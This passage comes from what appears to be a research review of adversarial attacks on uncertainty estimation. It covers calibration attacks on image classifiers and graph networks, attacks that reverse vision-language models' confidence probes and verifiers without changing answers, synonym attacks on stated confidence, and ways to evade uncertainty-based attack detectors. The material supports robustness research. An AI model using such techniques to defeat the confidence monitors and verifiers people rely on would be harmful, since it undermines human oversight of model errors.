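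Monte Carlo dropout helped a little, and running 30 passes instead of 10 made no difference. In the full-access tests, Galil and El-Yaniv could attack either the entropy over the dropout passes or the softmax confidence of a single pass without dropout. For all but the smallest budgets, attacking the softmax confidence damaged the entropy more than attacking the entropy itself. They suspect that this is because attacking the softmax score affects the margin more directly. Switching to a different uncertainty measure therefore gives little protection if that measure depends on the same margin.

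The result was the same for SelectiveNet, a type of network with a separate output that learns which images to reject. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, accepted 77.8% of the test images and was wrong on 0.67% of those. With full access to the network and a budget of 0.005, an attack on the softmax confidence raised that error rate to 8.29%, and an attack on the rejection output raised it to 7.72%. The network was wrong on 6.46% of all test images, and 8.29% of 77.8% is 6.45%, so under the softmax attack it accepted almost every image it got wrong.

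### Why ensembles did somewhat better

When the attacker computed the changes on ResNet50s, an ensemble of five ResNet50s had an area of 279.1, compared with 436.9 for a single ResNet50. In the full-access tests, larger ensembles resisted the attack better than smaller ones, and even the smallest did better than a single network. However, a budget of 0.005 still made the area for the ensembles about eight times as large.

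The linear model of an ensemble explains part of the advantage, which Galil and El-Yaniv do not explain. In that model, averaging shrinks only the part of the weights that differs between members, so an attacker with full access has less to exploit than in a single network.

The linear model does not explain why the ensemble also did better against input changes computed on other networks, because those changes work mainly through the part that all ensemble members share.

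### How far calibration can be pushed

A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the predictions. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, asked how far an attacker could separate confidence from accuracy without changing labels. They defined four attacks:

- An underconfidence attack lowers the confidence of every prediction.
- An overconfidence attack raises it.
- A random confidence attack picks a target confidence at random for each image and moves the confidence towards it.
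- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv did.

They also derived the largest expected calibration error (ECE) that any such attack can cause. Let q be the accuracy and K the number of classes. A wrong prediction adds most to the error when its confidence is 1, because its accuracy is 0 and the gap is 1. A correct prediction adds most when its confidence is as low as possible. The top class of K can't have a probability below 1/K, since the probabilities sum to 1, so the gap is at most 1 − 1/K. Weighting the two gaps by the shares of correct and wrong predictions gives

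ECE ≤ q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K.

Sorting predictions into bins cannot raise the total, because gaps in opposite directions within a bin partly cancel. At 90% accuracy, the bound is 0.55 with two classes and 0.991 with 100, so an attacker can distort confidence far more when there are many classes.

The experiments used 500 test images per dataset and a budget of 0.05, ten times the 0.005 in the ImageNet result. The attacker could see the network's output probabilities but not its parameters, and could make up to 1,000 attempts per image. For a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the results were:

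| Attack | Needs true labels | ECE | Average confidence | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.052 | 0.916 | |
| Underconfidence | No | 0.540 | 0.465 | 74 |
| Overconfidence | No | 0.124 | 0.996 | 16 |
| Random confidence | No | 0.558 | 0.514 | 69 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Yes | 0.606 | 0.502 | 73 |

Knowing the true labels made the attacks only a little more effective, because when a network is right 88% of the time, lowering its confidence in every prediction is nearly the same as lowering it only for correct ones. Raising confidence in every prediction did less harm, because confidence was already high and the predictions were usually correct. Larger networks were not clearly safer. The maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE of a ResNet-152 to 0.539, though it took slightly more queries.

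Obadinma and colleagues attribute the difference between the measured error of 0.606 and the bound of 0.991 to the limited number of attempts. But in their tests the error began to level off at about 500 attempts, half the number allowed. The attack's objective is a more likely reason. The attack lowers confidence by narrowing the gap between the top class and the runner-up, so it can end with those two near 0.5 and the other 98 classes near zero. If no correct prediction fell below 0.5, the highest possible error would be 0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 1 = 0.56, which is close to the measured value.

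High calibration error doesn't always mean that the ranking of predictions by confidence has changed. If an underconfidence attack lowered every confidence value by a similar amount, it would mainly harm systems with a fixed confidence threshold, which would refer almost every case to a human.

### Lowering confidence is easier than raising it

To compare raising and lowering confidence fairly, Obadinma and colleagues took images with a confidence close to 80% or 90% and tried to move that confidence ten percentage points in each direction. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, lowering it from 90% took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. From 80%, lowering it took 6.5 and raising it took 9.8.

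They give no reason, but the softmax function suggests one. With two classes, a confidence of 90% corresponds to a logit margin of 2.20. Lowering it to 80% means reducing the margin to 1.39, a change of 0.81. Raising it to 99% means increasing the margin to 4.60, a change of 2.40, and no finite margin gives 100%. Starting from 80%, moving down to 70% requires a change of 0.54, and moving up to 90% requires 0.81. The ratio of these two changes is 1.5, the same as the ratio of the query counts.

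For a vision transformer, which is not built on convolutions, the difference was much larger than this arithmetic predicts. Starting from 80% confidence, lowering it took 8.8 queries and raising it took 55.8. This may be partly because an attacker can lower confidence by strengthening any one rival class, but must weaken all 99 to raise it.

### Whether detectors notice

Obadinma and colleagues also tested three detectors designed for ordinary attacks, which change the label. Two of them look for unusual patterns in the network's internal activations, and one looks at the frequency spectrum of the image. On CIFAR-100, their AUROCs for telling altered images from unaltered ones were 0.90, 0.998 and 1.00 when the attack changed labels. For the maximum miscalibration attack, they fell to 0.55, 0.89 and 0.72. Heat maps of the image regions that contributed to each label hardly changed.

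The results were less worrying on a dataset of German traffic signs, where the detectors still scored 0.87, 0.93 and 0.99 for maximum miscalibration when the attacker used gradients. These attacks are therefore often, but not always, harder to detect than ordinary ones. The larger budget also makes the images easier to flag than a budget of 0.005 would.

### Attacks that need no labels

Galil and El-Yaniv had to know which predictions were correct to reverse their order. They acknowledge that this requirement is a weakness for large-scale attacks, and suggest that a more accurate model could supply the answers. The requirement also limits the damage an attacker can do to a model used for new cases, such as patients without a diagnosis.

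In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who raises or lowers a prediction's uncertainty, whether or not the prediction is correct. Raising it could make a doctor recheck every tumour outline that a model draws, while lowering it could make a crowd-counting system look reliable when it is undercounting in bad light. The researchers tested only attacks that lower uncertainty, and gave the attacker full access to the model.

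The most effective method pushed the predictions of all ensemble members, or of all dropout passes, towards the class that their average already favoured. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the variance and the entropy without reducing accuracy.

They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the models had not learned, and altered only the unfamiliar ones. Any label a model gives these images is wrong, so the attacker knows the prediction is an error without knowing what the image shows. Without the attack, the models mostly rejected the unfamiliar images first. As the attack budget grew towards 8/255, they began to reject the familiar ones first.

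Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find that ensembles were the least robust method they tested, which seems to contradict Galil and El-Yaniv. From similar starting levels, an attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the variance to about a millionth for an ensemble and about a ten-thousandth for a network trained with dropout. The difference in method could explain the conflict, since Galil and El-Yaniv took a single step and measured the order of the predictions, while Ledda and colleagues took 150 steps and measured the uncertainty itself. The five networks in an ensemble are fixed and can disagree in only a few ways, so 150 steps may be enough to remove all their disagreement. Dropout draws a new random network at every pass, so the attack has to make networks agree that had not been drawn when it was computed.

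Keeping the prediction fixed was harder when the model labelled every pixel of an image. Uncertainty in this task is highest along the edges of objects, where the label changes abruptly, and the attack on the variance did little to reduce it. Pushing the whole image towards one class, usually the background, did work. It removed the uncertainty by removing the objects from the output, which anyone looking at the output would notice.

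### Making the unfamiliar look familiar

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, studied inputs unlike the training data. They trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which a good model should reject. The models rejected any prediction made with less than 90% confidence. The attacker had full access to the model and pushed each image further towards the class the model already predicted. In one case, a model classified the digit 4 as an airplane with about 50% confidence, and the attack raised this above 90%.

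The table gives the percentage of house numbers that each model rejected. DUQ measures the distance between an image's features and the centre of each class. DUE and SNGP place a Gaussian process on top of features that are constrained to preserve distances.

| Method | No attack | Budget 0.016 | Budget 0.031 | Budget 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 100 | 72 | 13 | 4 |
| DUE | 95 | 81 | 80 | 82 |
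| SNGP | 90 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ensemble | 53 | about 40 | 59 | 76 |

DUE, which comes from van Amersfoort and colleagues' work on feature collapse, held up well on house numbers. But when Zeng and colleagues trained the models on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, an attack with a budget of 0.1 reduced DUE's rejection rate from 69% to 1%. DUQ, which did badly on house numbers at the larger budgets, still rejected 78% of the letters, down from 98%. None of these methods resisted the attack on both datasets, so a good result on one is weak evidence that a method is robust in general.

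Oddly, the ensemble rejected more house numbers under the larger attack budgets than with no attack. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best budget differs between datasets, but the rising rejection rate may also reflect a weak attack more than a robust ensemble. They attacked the ensembles in one step and the other models in ten, and a single large step can overshoot the region where confidence is high. Galil and El-Yaniv also found that larger one-step changes sometimes did less harm than smaller ones.

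### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies items partly by their connections. In a network of bank accounts, for example, each account is a node, each transaction is an edge between two nodes, and the model might label each account fraudulent or legitimate. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended calibration attacks from images to such models. The attacker has full access to the model but can only add or remove edges at the node under attack, much as a fraudster can choose whom to pay but can't control other people's transactions.

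Edges can't change by tiny amounts, and changing a single one may flip the label. When Dang and colleagues adapted the underconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues, it failed on 24 of 100 nodes. They then changed the objective to push all class probabilities towards equality, instead of only closing the gap between the top two, and made the search avoid edges likely to flip the label. The new attack worked on all 100 nodes and lowered confidence by 0.364 on average, compared with 0.285 for the adapted one.

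Adding and removing edges at random also worked on all 100 nodes, and lowered the confidence by 0.237. In images, by contrast, random noise does almost nothing compared with a worst-case change of the same size. A node may have only a few edges, so each one is a large part of the model's information about it. The drop in confidence may even be reasonable, because a new edge can be real evidence, such as a payment from an account to a known fraudster, unlike a shift of one brightness level in a photograph.

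The effect on calibration was smaller for graphs than for images. With temperature scaling, the underconfidence attack raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on PubMed, a network of medical papers, from 0.055 to 0.135. On a network of Reddit posts, the ECE stayed at or below 0.012 for every calibration method tested.

Dang and colleagues also state a theorem that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. For underconfidence, the argument is sound. If every confidence falls to 1/K, the ECE is the accuracy minus 1/K, which grows with accuracy. For overconfidence, however, their formula gives an error of 1 − 1/K to a model that is always right and fully confident, which is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition. If every confidence is 1, the ECE is one minus the accuracy, so a more accurate model is less vulnerable. Obadinma and colleagues reached the same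 conclusion from their experiments.

### Access and transfer

The attacks on unfamiliar inputs and on graphs rely on full access to the model, which few outsiders have. Obadinma and colleagues needed only the output probabilities, but their method would not work on a service that shows users only a label. Query limits would slow it down, although 73 queries per image is not many.

An attacker with full access to a model does not always do more damage than one limited to trial and error. When Obadinma and colleagues used gradients against the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack brought the ECE to only 0.187, compared with 0.606 by trial and error. Gradient steps tended to flip the label, so the researchers randomly discarded most of each step to keep it unchanged. A better way to keep the label unchanged would probably have allowed more damage, so the lower figure does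 not guarantee safety.

An attacker who can see only the target model's labels has to compute the input changes on other models. Galil and El-Yaniv showed that this works, but they used ten networks trained on the same public dataset as the target. An outsider attacking a hospital's model is unlikely to have the scans it was trained on. Galil and El-Yaniv also checked the target's label after each change, which let them keep its accuracy exactly constant.

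Without that check, a change that preserves the label on one model may not preserve it on another. Obadinma and colleagues computed underconfidence attacks on a vision transformer and applied them to a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.104 with the query-based method and to 0.196 with the gradient-based method, compared with 0.540 when they attacked it directly.

They then applied the changes to an ensemble of both networks. With gradients, its average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, but its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the accuracy must have been at least 0.89 before the attack and at most about 0.69 after it. The attack changed many of the ensemble's labels, which anyone monitoring its accuracy would have noticed.

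## The case that confidence can be manipulated on its own: vision-language and language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. An attacker who wants to change only the model's confidence must preserve every token of that answer, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv only had to preserve a class label. In August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues showed that an attacker can reverse the order of the model's confidence values without changing its answers. They also tested which methods of measuring confidence withstand the attack.

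### The same answers in the opposite order

The attacks targeted four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters: InternVL3.5, Molmo2, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3. Two of the three benchmarks, GQA and VQAv2, have varied questions about pictures, and the third, POPE, has yes-or-no questions. Each combination of model and benchmark used 1,000 items, half of which the model answered correctly. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

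They tested seven readouts:

- the probability the model gave to the words of its answer
- a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the question
- a probe that reads them at the end of the answer
- two versions of a score for how stable the model's internal state is under small disturbances
- a combination of the individual readouts
- an "answer-coupled" probe, which reads only the few directions in the activations that decide between the chosen words and their closest rivals.

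Seven readouts on twelve combinations give 84 results. Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven readouts was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the combination. After it, the median was 0.09 or lower in all twelve, and 83 of the 84 results were below 0.5, so the ranking was reversed. The researchers excluded the 41 items out of 12,000 whose answers changed.

To see how this would affect a working system, they set a threshold on the combined readout that accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered pictures. The attack targeted a different readout, the answer probability. In the worst case, InternVL on POPE, it moved 84.8% of the wrong answers from rejected to accepted. At the benchmark's natural mix of easy and hard questions, InternVL is right 89.5% of the time. The threshold raised accuracy among accepted answers to 96.1% on unaltered pictures, but under attack it fell to 65.4%,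 so a user would have done better to accept every answer. The same was true for 8 of the 12 combinations, and for all 12 when the attack targeted the combined readout itself.

### An attacker who does not know which answers are correct

In these tests, as in those of Galil and El-Yaniv, the attacker knew which answers were correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the model's original confidence, lowering it where it was high and raising it where it was low. On the question probe and the answer probe, this attack reduced the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is still below chance but far from zero.

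The gap arises because an attacker without labels inherits the readout's mistakes. Exactly reversing the readout's ranking turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, since the pairs it originally ranked wrongly are now ranked correctly. A more accurate readout therefore gives the attacker better guidance.

### Pairs that share an answer

AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one. Some of these pairs have the same answer text, such as two questions that both got "yes", and others have different text. Suppose that after an attack four items have these scores:

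| Item | Answer | Correct? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | right | 0.4 |
| B | red | right | 0.6 |
| C | yes | wrong | 0.7 |
| D | blue | wrong | 0.5 |

There are four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A and C share an answer, and the wrong one has higher confidence, so the AUROC for same-answer pairs is 0. Of the other three pairs, only B and D are in the right order, so their AUROC is 1/3. Weighting each figure by its share of the pairs gives the total:

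1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4.

This is only arithmetic and holds for any set of scores, but it separates two kinds of information. A readout can do fairly well on pairs with different answers just by tracking which answers tend to be right. When both items have the same answer, the readout has to use something about the particular picture and question. An attacker can reverse the order of a same-answer pair only if the ranges of scores it can produce for the two items overlap.

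The split helps to explain the only AUROC that stayed above 0.5, the answer-coupled probe's 0.520 on Molmo and POPE. With only yes-or-no answers, about half the pairs shared an answer, and the attacker could make the scores overlap for only 36% of those. On InternVL and POPE, about half the pairs also shared an answer, but the attacker made the scores overlap for 99.8% of those, and the AUROC fell to 0.002. Holding the answer fixed restricts the directions that the answer-coupled probe reads, which may explain why it did best. But the probe was weak on Molmo and POPE even before the attack, with an AUROC of 0.671, and the confidence interval around 0.520 includes chance.

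### Holding more than the answer fixed

But the models in these tests always write the most probable next token, so an unchanged answer shows only that the same token came first at each step. If an attack lowers the top token's probability from 90% to 55%, the answer stays the same, but the model's prediction has changed and lower confidence is a reasonable response. To show that confidence can move on its own, an experiment has to limit the change in the other probabilities too.

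Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), summed over all possible next tokens t,

where p is the distribution for the original picture and q the one for the altered picture. They rejected any step of the attack that took the divergence above 0.2 nats at any position in the answer. With two possible tokens, this would still let the leading one fall from 90% to about 62%. A tighter limit of 0.05 nats would let it fall to about 78%.

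The table shows the AUROC of the answer probe, averaged over the three benchmarks. The last column gives the divergence caused by random noise of one brightness level per pixel.

| Model | No attack | No limit | 0.2 nats | 0.05 nats | Divergence from noise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.009 |
| Molmo | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.004 |
| LLaVA | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
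| Gemma | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.114 |

On average, 62% of the fall in AUROC remained when the change in token probabilities was limited to 0.2 nats, and 36% remained at 0.05. Most of the effect therefore doesn't need large changes in these probabilities, though it may still depend on smaller ones. For InternVL, Molmo and LLaVA, 0.2 nats is 22 to 68 times the change caused by faint noise, and at the 0.05 limit their AUROC mostly returned above 0.5. So much of the attack on these three models seems to work by changing how probability is shared among the tokens, although the tighter limit also makes the search harder by rejecting so many steps.

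Gemma provides the stronger evidence. It is so sensitive to its input that faint noise alone causes a divergence of 0.114 nats, and a limit of 0.2 leaves little room for further divergence. Under that limit, sampled answers for the altered and original pictures differed no more than answers from two runs on the same picture. Yet 83% to 93% of the fall in AUROC remained. These tests used only 100 to 150 items per combination and covered only the two simple probes.

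The team also report that over 99% of the change in the models' activations lay outside the eight directions that decide the answer. This is less striking than it sounds, because the activations have 2,048 to 3,840 dimensions and eight directions chosen at random would contain even less of the change.

### Robust probes know less

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to make probes harder to attack by training new ones on the same activations, with a penalty for the largest change that an attack caused in the probe's output. For Gemma on POPE, a light penalty gave an AUROC of 0.865 without an attack and 0.061 with one. A heavy penalty raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered the AUROC without an attack to 0.629.

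They set two criteria for success in advance. A probe's AUROC had to exceed 0.55 under attack, which is not a high bar, and on unaltered pictures the probe had to beat a score based only on how often each answer text is right. None of the probes met both criteria. The closest, for LLaVA and POPE, reached an AUROC of 0.755 without an attack and 0.536 with one.

A probe can't change the activations it reads, so it can only ignore the parts an attacker can move, and those parts evidently carry much of the information about whether the answer is correct. Retraining the model's image encoder might change the activations, but the researchers did not try this. For eleven of the twelve combinations, they also trained against a weaker attack than the one they tested with, so training against a stronger attack might work somewhat better.

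### A second model as judge

Another option is to give the picture, question and answer to a separate model, called a verifier, and ask whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested twelve pairs of answering model and verifier. The attacker always had full access to the answering model. When the attacker also had full access to the verifier, the answering model's answer still had to stay the same.

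| Attacker's access to the verifier | AUROC, all 12 pairs | AUROC, 9 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Sees accept or reject | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Sees the score | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Full access | 0.287 | 0.223 |

The second column of results leaves out three pairs with Molmo as the verifier, because the attack's gradients did not quite match how Molmo processes images. The attack with no access did slightly better than the one with access to decisions, probably because it used the correct labels to pick the most harmful of the images already made for the answering model.

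The verifiers were not very good even before the attack. But a separate verifier helps if outsiders can't reach it, since the answering model's own readout had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same pictures. Hiding the verifier's score also seems worthwhile. An attacker who could see the score needed only 600 queries to bring the average AUROC below 0.5. One who saw only decisions could reverse about half of them, and failed on the items where the verifier had been most certain.

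### Long answers

Two long answers are rarely identical, so the attacker has to corrupt the ranking by moving each score separately. The researchers prompted three of the models to reason before answering, which produced median answer lengths of 77 to 97 tokens. Molmo wrote fairly long answers without such a prompt.

| Model | Question probe, before → after | Answer probe, before → after | Answer probability, before → after |
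|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.52 → 0.08 |
| LLaVA | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.58 | 0.55 → 0.35 |
| Molmo | 0.68 → 0.43 | 0.62 → 0.43 | 0.54 → 0.18 |
| Gemma | 0.67 → 0.38 | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.63 → 0.33 |

The probes held up against the attack on InternVL and LLaVA but not on the other two models. The answer probability failed on all four, though it was already nearly useless on three of them before the attack. Only about 3% of the attack's steps kept a long answer identical, so the probes may have held up partly because the attack's search was restricted. But this figure was the same for all four models, so it can't explain the difference between them. Model size, answer length and sensitivity to noise can't explain it either, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues leave it unexplained.

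### What the attack requires

The attack requires full access to the answering model and a new search for every picture. Altered pictures that lowered the AUROC of the answer probability by 0.44 to 0.76 on one model lowered it by at most 0.05 on another, a much weaker transfer than Galil and El-Yaniv found between image classifiers. Adding the same change to every picture did about as much harm as random noise. A person looking closely could see the alteration in a minority of pictures.

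Simple defences helped only partly. Under strong JPEG compression, the attacker could still move the score 38% to 76% as far as without it, and the compression changed 3% to 36% of the model's answers. Averaging the score over noisy copies of the picture seemed to work better against the original attack, keeping the AUROC at 0.78 for LLaVA on GQA, but an attack that accounted for the noise lowered it to 0.20.

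The researchers did not attack estimators that sample several answers and compare them, such as semantic entropy. These estimators depend on the whole distribution of answers, so their estimates can change even when the most probable answer stays the same. Whether these estimators are harder to attack remains untested.

### Rewording a question

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 3% of its range, so researchers add typos, replace words with synonyms or paraphrase the whole question. These edits can change the answer, and lower confidence in a different answer may be reasonable. Experiments can isolate the effect on confidence only if they hold the answer fixed, and many experiments don't do this.

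Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 uncertainty methods on trivia and maths questions, using Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They added one or two typos, or put three earlier questions and answers before the new one. Most methods still separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation weakened this separation more, especially for methods that use token probabilities on GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare several sampled answers were less affected. The models generated new answers each time, so some of the decline may come from changes in the answers. The evaluation also measured only how the scores ranked the answers, so it could not detect a shift that raised every score equally.

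The evidence on paraphrases is mixed. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), the probabilities that models gave to a set of choices correlated weakly between paraphrases of the same sentence, with correlations below 0.2 for all but one model. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports much greater stability. Across 24 scenarios, at least 93.8% of paraphrases kept the estimated probabilities within a preset margin, although reordering the same information sometimes affected them. Neither experiment held the model's choice fixed.

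Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of confidence on two wordings of each of 1,500 factual questions. One method sampled 16 answers and used the share that agreed as the confidence. Rewording the question changed this share by 0.163 on average. Chance could account for much of that change. If a model gives its most common answer half the time under both wordings, the shares from two sets of 16 samples will still differ by 0.14 on average.

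Confidence stated in words moved by only 0.025, mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%. In a separate test on difficult factual questions, its AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.825 for the sampling method. Like the probes trained to resist attack, stated confidence was more stable but less informative.

### Keeping the meaning of the answer fixed

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, came closer to isolating confidence. They varied the wording of the prompt and compared confidence only between answers with the same meaning, even if worded differently. They tested ten methods on eleven language models and found that most were stable. This result does not conflict with the attacks on pictures, because the changes were ordinary rewordings, not ones an attacker had searched for.

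Most of the methods also reacted too little when the meaning of the answer changed. Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show why the usual measures can miss this. Each question has a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the model answers it correctly with probability 1 − d. An estimator that returns 1 − d for every answer to that question, right or wrong, is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83. It identifies difficult questions well but cannot help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. A method that ignores the answer can also look very robust to changes in wording.

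### Attacks on stated confidence

An attacker who sees only a model's text can still search for words that lower its stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, removed each word of a question in turn to find the words that affected stated confidence most, then replaced those with synonyms. Averaged over two models, three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence, the attack lowered stated confidence on 29% of questions, by 18.5 percentage points.

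How the model was asked for its confidence made a large difference to how often the attack worked. When Llama-3-8B gave only an answer and a confidence for questions from TruthfulQA, its confidence averaged 87%, and the attack lowered it on only 7% of questions. When the model first rated each step of its reasoning, its confidence started at 61%, and the attack lowered it on 43% of questions. This fits the finding that stated confidence often looks stable because it stays near the top of the scale.

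Obadinma and Zhu also optimised strings of words to append to the instructions that accompany every question. Their strongest attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%, and most of the defences they tried did not help or made things worse. However, the attacks did not have to keep the answer the same. The synonym attack changed 22% of the answers that had been correct and 35% of those that had been wrong. A cruder attack that also swapped and deleted words changed 42% and 74%, respectively. The results show that stated confidence is fragile, but not that it can change without the answer changing.

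### Steering confidence from the inside

Researchers can also leave the input alone and change the model's activations directly. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared activations from cases of high and low stated confidence to find a direction that separates them. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations raised or lowered the stated confidence roughly in proportion to the multiple. The model rated its confidence without solving the problem, so it gave no answer that could change or that the rating could describe.

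*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers a cleaner test by shifting the activations at one position just after the answer, which raised or lowered the confidence the model then stated. Because a language model generates text from left to right, a shift there cannot affect the answer already generated. The same shift at the first token of the answer had no effect, which suggests that the model forms its confidence after answering and stores it for later use.

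A model's stated confidence also seems partly separate from its willingness to stick with an answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a direction for confidence with one for committing to an answer instead of reconsidering it. Pushing down along the confidence direction moved stated confidence by more than 2 points on a scale from 0 to 9 at almost every starting level, while the commitment direction moved it by less than 1 point.

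Steering shows that a model's confidence can change separately from its answer, but few attackers can edit activations. Khanmohammadi and colleagues connected steering to input changes by measuring how their altered pictures changed the activations, then adding that change while the model processed the original picture. The answer probe's score fell by 0.15 to 0.51, depending on the model, while a random change of the same size lowered it by at most 0.12. On average, 96% of the answers stayed the same. The added change also lowered the score when the picture was plain grey, so its effect did not depend on what the picture showed.

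## The case that uncertainty gives warning of a manipulated input

Most attacks on classifiers are designed to change the label without regard to the uncertainty estimate. Some researchers have argued that the estimate should therefore reveal the attack. A pixel change computed from a gradient is unlike anything in the training data, so the altered image should fall outside the region the model has learned. Epistemic uncertainty should be high there, and a system that refers uncertain cases to a person would catch altered images along with difficult ones.

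### The early evidence

Rawat and colleagues tested this idea on four kinds of Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits. For each image, they sampled many predictions and computed the predictive entropy, the mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of predictions that differ from the most common one. If 70 of 100 predictions are a 3, the variation ratio is 0.3. They then attacked the images with the fast gradient sign method, with the gradient taken from the averaged prediction's error. Accuracy fell quickly, and all three measures rose well above their values on unaltered digits.

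Random noise raised the measures in much the same way. Rawat and colleagues suggest that, for these networks, attacked images may lie away from the training data, as noisy ones do. The measures therefore can't be used to distinguish an attack from a bad scan, but both are worth checking.

An early detector rejected any image whose predictions varied too much between dropout passes. According to Ledda and colleagues, it caught 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images and wrongly rejected only 1% of ordinary ones.

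Smith and Gal asked which measure of uncertainty suits this task. In theory, mutual information is the better choice, because a detector based on predictive entropy would raise false alarms on clean but ambiguous images. But mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so an attack that makes that prediction confidently wrong removes most of the warning. Suppose there are ten classes, so that the entropy can be as high as 3.32 bits. If an attack raises the average probability of a wrong class to 95%, the mutual information can be at most 0.44 bits. At 99.9%, the limit is 0.015 bits.

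### Wrong, confident and low in uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues describe an attack called "High-Confidence Low-Uncertainty". It searches for a change to an image that raises the model's probability for a wrong class above 95% while keeping the uncertainty no higher than it was for the original. An image altered this way will pass any uncertainty threshold that the original passes.

Another attack got past the dropout detector with a success rate of 98%. It pushed the average prediction over the dropout passes towards the most likely wrong class. Ledda and colleagues explain that the variance first grows as the prediction moves from the correct class to the wrong one, because the passes disagree, and then falls once the wrong class is well ahead and the passes agree again.

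Uncertainty can therefore expose an attack that stops soon after the label flips, while the passes still disagree strongly, but miss one that continues until they agree on the wrong answer. Continuing requires a larger change to the image. The attack on the dropout detector did need a notably large change, so the detector at least made the attack harder.

### Attacks that did not target uncertainty

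An attacker may not need to consider uncertainty. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four models that output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The distribution has one positive number per class, which works like a count of evidence. With two classes, counts of 2 and 2 give each class a probability of 0.5, as do counts of 200 and 200, but the larger counts represent much more evidence. Such a model can estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass.

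The researchers used a multi-step gradient attack designed only to make the label wrong, with a cap on the Euclidean length of the change. They then used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the model's certainty distinguished its correct predictions from its wrong ones. The score is 100 if the model is more certain of every correct prediction than of any wrong one. Sensorless Drive is a dataset of numerical measurements, not images.

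| Model | CIFAR-10, no attack | Length 0.2 | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 | Sensorless Drive, no attack | Length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 98.7 | 56.2 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 99.7 | 8.3 |
| PriorNet | 92.9 | 60.5 | 37.6 | 24.9 | 99.8 | 10.5 |
| DDNet | 97.6 | 78.3 | 18.1 | 0.8 | 99.7 | 11.9 |
| EvNet | 97.9 | 57.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 | 99.9 | 22.9 |

The area falls partly because the attack leaves fewer correct predictions, and a score that carries no information gets an area equal to the share of predictions that are correct. But a perfect ranking would still get 100 as long as any correct predictions remained, so the estimates also failed to separate them from the wrong ones. The figures don't show whether the ranking became useless or was reversed.

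Kopetzki and colleagues also tried to use uncertainty to tell attacked inputs from unaltered ones. As the attacks grew stronger, accuracy fell sharply, but detection did not improve correspondingly. In one example, altered versions of a frog picture were classified as a deer or a bird, with certainty similar to or higher than that for the original. PostNet and DDNet were better at detecting attacks made with the one-step fast gradient sign method. Rawat and colleagues also used that method, so their encouraging results may partly reflect a weak attack.

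Kopetzki and colleagues also question whether detection is the right goal. They argue that if a change means nothing to a person, the model should ideally keep the correct label, not merely flag the image. If a system rejects every attacked image, an attacker can still stop it from answering.

### Attacks that lower entropy

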